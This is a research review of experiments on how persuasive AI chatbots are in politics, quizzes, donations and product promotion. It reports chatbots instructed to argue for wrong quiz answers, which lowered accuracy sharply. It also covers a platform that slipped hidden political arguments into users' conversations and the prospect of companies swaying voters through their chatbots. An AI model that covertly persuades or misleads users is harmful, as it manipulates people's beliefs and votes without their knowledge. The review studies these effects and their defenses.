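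The evidence on whether providing information makes chatbots more persuasive is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the same instruction to provide information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 points to 20 but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. People did not change their minds more in conversations with more explicit sources and numbers. Different models and issues may explain the conflict, and rating how prominently a chatbot cites evidence is also different from counting its claims.

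Quiz questions have answers that researchers can mark as correct, which political issues rarely do. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave Americans ten two-choice questions about general knowledge and events in the next two weeks. The most accurate participants won bonuses. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Participants knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, and they could not search the web.

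| | Correct when persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuader | – | – | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 75.3% |
| AI persuader | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 78.9% |

Participants became more confident but no more accurate, so they would have done as well by ignoring their persuaders. Because each persuader's side was chosen at random, only the content of the argument could have helped participants find the right answer. Yet their accuracy differed by 27 points depending on which side the AI was assigned.

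This is the clearest evidence of manipulation in any of the experiments, because readers who understood how the persuader chose its side would not have followed it so readily. But the participants could not look anything up, and most of the questions were trivia they had little reason to care about. People who can use a search engine, or who have years of experience with an issue, might resist better.

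### Warnings

The table predicts that warnings will have little effect on readers who already discount what they read. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a few-sentence warning that language models can sound confident, can be instructed to persuade, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

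The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Participants' expectations were evidently wrong enough that a few sentences made a large difference. An effect measured on unwarned people is therefore a poor estimate of the effect on an audience that knows what AI persuaders do.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take. Knowing this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning, and about half the usual change remained. By the averaging rule of Bayesian persuasion, someone who knows that a sender will argue for a given side regardless of the facts should not expect to move towards that side. The remaining shift could still reflect real learning, because the models mostly argued against people's views, and some people may never have heard the best arguments for the other side.

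Recognizing an attempt to persuade does not stop it from working either. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants changed their minds even though they rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic.

Warnings can also make good arguments less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 and instructed to stay truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician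 from that party.

The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Among participants who saw no warning, 34% completely abandoned their initial view, compared with 22% of those who saw the strong warning. Those who saw the strong warning also wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. If the economists are right, the warning left people less accurate.

A politician who wants to protect a false belief could therefore accuse the AI of bias instead of answering its arguments, just as an opponent of the ballot measure could tell voters that every analysis is worthless. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. But their questions had no agreed answers, so they could not test whether the warning made people more discerning or only more skeptical.

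Commercial labels may have less effect than either warning. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 study of chatbots that promote products, the researchers added a "Sponsored" label and told participants that the chatbot would promote some items. Participants chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, only slightly less often than without these disclosures.

### Repeated conversations and the passage of time

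Readers might learn to discount a sender who repeatedly tries to persuade them, or their resistance might wear down. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, the AI was initially about 13 points ahead of human persuaders at getting participants to choose its answer. This lead shrank by about one point with each question, which implies a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' influence stayed the same.

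The participants did not see the correct answers until the end, so they cannot have learned from their mistakes. They may have grown tired of the AI's style, which 91% of them identified as a machine's. Ten questions in half an hour are too few to show whether the decline would continue.

Over eight weeks, Velez and colleagues found no sign that repetition made hidden persuasion stronger. They used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to mention a basic income. The top third later averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further than the bottom third's.

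Neither experiment tested the kind of repetition that is most dangerous according to the theory, where a voter counts one report three times because they believe it comes from three sources. Participants in both experiments knew they were talking to the same partner each time.

The effects of a conversation also keep fading after the first month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's advantage over people had shrunk to 1.5 points.

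The fading of persuasive effects matters less when people act immediately. In their final experiment, the researchers let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later, but the charity had already received the first one.

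Getting people to act may also require different methods from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real British petitions to measure what people did after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behavior can be unrelated, and that conversations that contain a lot of information are less effective at producing political action.

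### When both sides have a chatbot

These experiments gave each participant one persuader arguing for one side of an issue, so they provide little evidence about the case in the third row of the table, where opposed senders reveal the truth.

We can guess at the effect of competition from the contest with professional canvassers, in which AI moved opinion about 6 points further than the canvassers did. If the effects simply added up, a voter who heard from an AI on one side and a canvasser on the other would move about 6 points toward the AI's side. If both sides used the same AI, the effects would cancel and the voter would end up where they started. Neither outcome would depend on which side was right, so the competition would not leave voters better informed.

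Adding up the effects may be the wrong approach, because a second chatbot can point out the first one's false claims. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, an opposing sender halved receivers' errors, but those receivers saw evidence that nobody could falsify. It is unclear whether voters could use one chatbot's corrections of another, since participants in the AI persuasion studies were poor at noticing false claims.

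The effects of opposing persuaders might not cancel exactly, even if both sides have equally good technology. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for a policy by 26 points among its opponents but lowered it by 12 points among its supporters. This gap may be because the opponents were easier to persuade than the supporters, rather than because the policy was easier to argue for than against. Velez and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a basic income.

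An experiment could test competition between persuaders by having each person talk to a chatbot on each side, in random order, about questions with known answers. If hearing opposing arguments helps people find the truth, those who hear both sides should answer more accurately than those who hear neither. If the amount of content decides which side persuades people, the side with the longer word limit should win them over even when it is wrong.

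Equal access also depends on AI companies. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, a chatbot declined to argue its assigned side in only one conversation, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that companies could tilt future contests by deciding which positions their models will defend. Chatbots might then argue for one campaign but not the other, even if both campaigns had access to them.

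### Outside paid conversations

Experiments that pay people to discuss politics remove the problem of getting their attention, which real persuaders face. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to sway elections because political messages have to compete for attention, people are generally skeptical of them, and political views are hard to change. Simon also expects people to discount chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results support this prediction, although most of the persuasive effect remained in their experiment.

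In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far as the 0.034 from eight weeks of hidden arguments. Low exposure to the hidden arguments explains only part of the gap. For people who received at least one hidden argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open chat.

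The same platform was more persuasive when the researchers asked its regular users to discuss a set topic. A chatbot instructed to praise social media moved their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

People rarely talk to chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Someone who had ten conversations a week at that 0.5% rate would have about one on elections every five months. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

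Hidden persuasion also risks losing users, and cheaper writing doesn't reduce that risk. Users who received the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. A company that argued more forcefully would probably lose more users. This risk works like a lying cost for a company that depends on its users' trust, but not for an anonymous account, which has no users to lose.

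Even small effects can matter when elections are close. If 30% of voters used a chatbot that moved its users' votes by 1 point, the result would shift by 0.3 points. That is a small return for eight weeks of effort, but it could decide a close race, and trying would cost the chatbot's owner almost nothing. Experiments on a national sample would miss the largest effects if, as *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts, those effects come from groups with little capacity of their own.

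Scarce attention also protects some people less than others. A voter who asks a chatbot how to vote has already given it their attention, and so has a donor who answers a charity's text message. For them, the survey experiments may be a better guide than the eight-week trial. Such voters may be few, but a company could influence them through its chatbot without being the one to bring up politics.

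Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch a company doing this by repeatedly asking its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers change. The method suits a public chatbot, which anyone can question, but it would not work on a network of fake accounts that choose whom to approach and write something different to each person.
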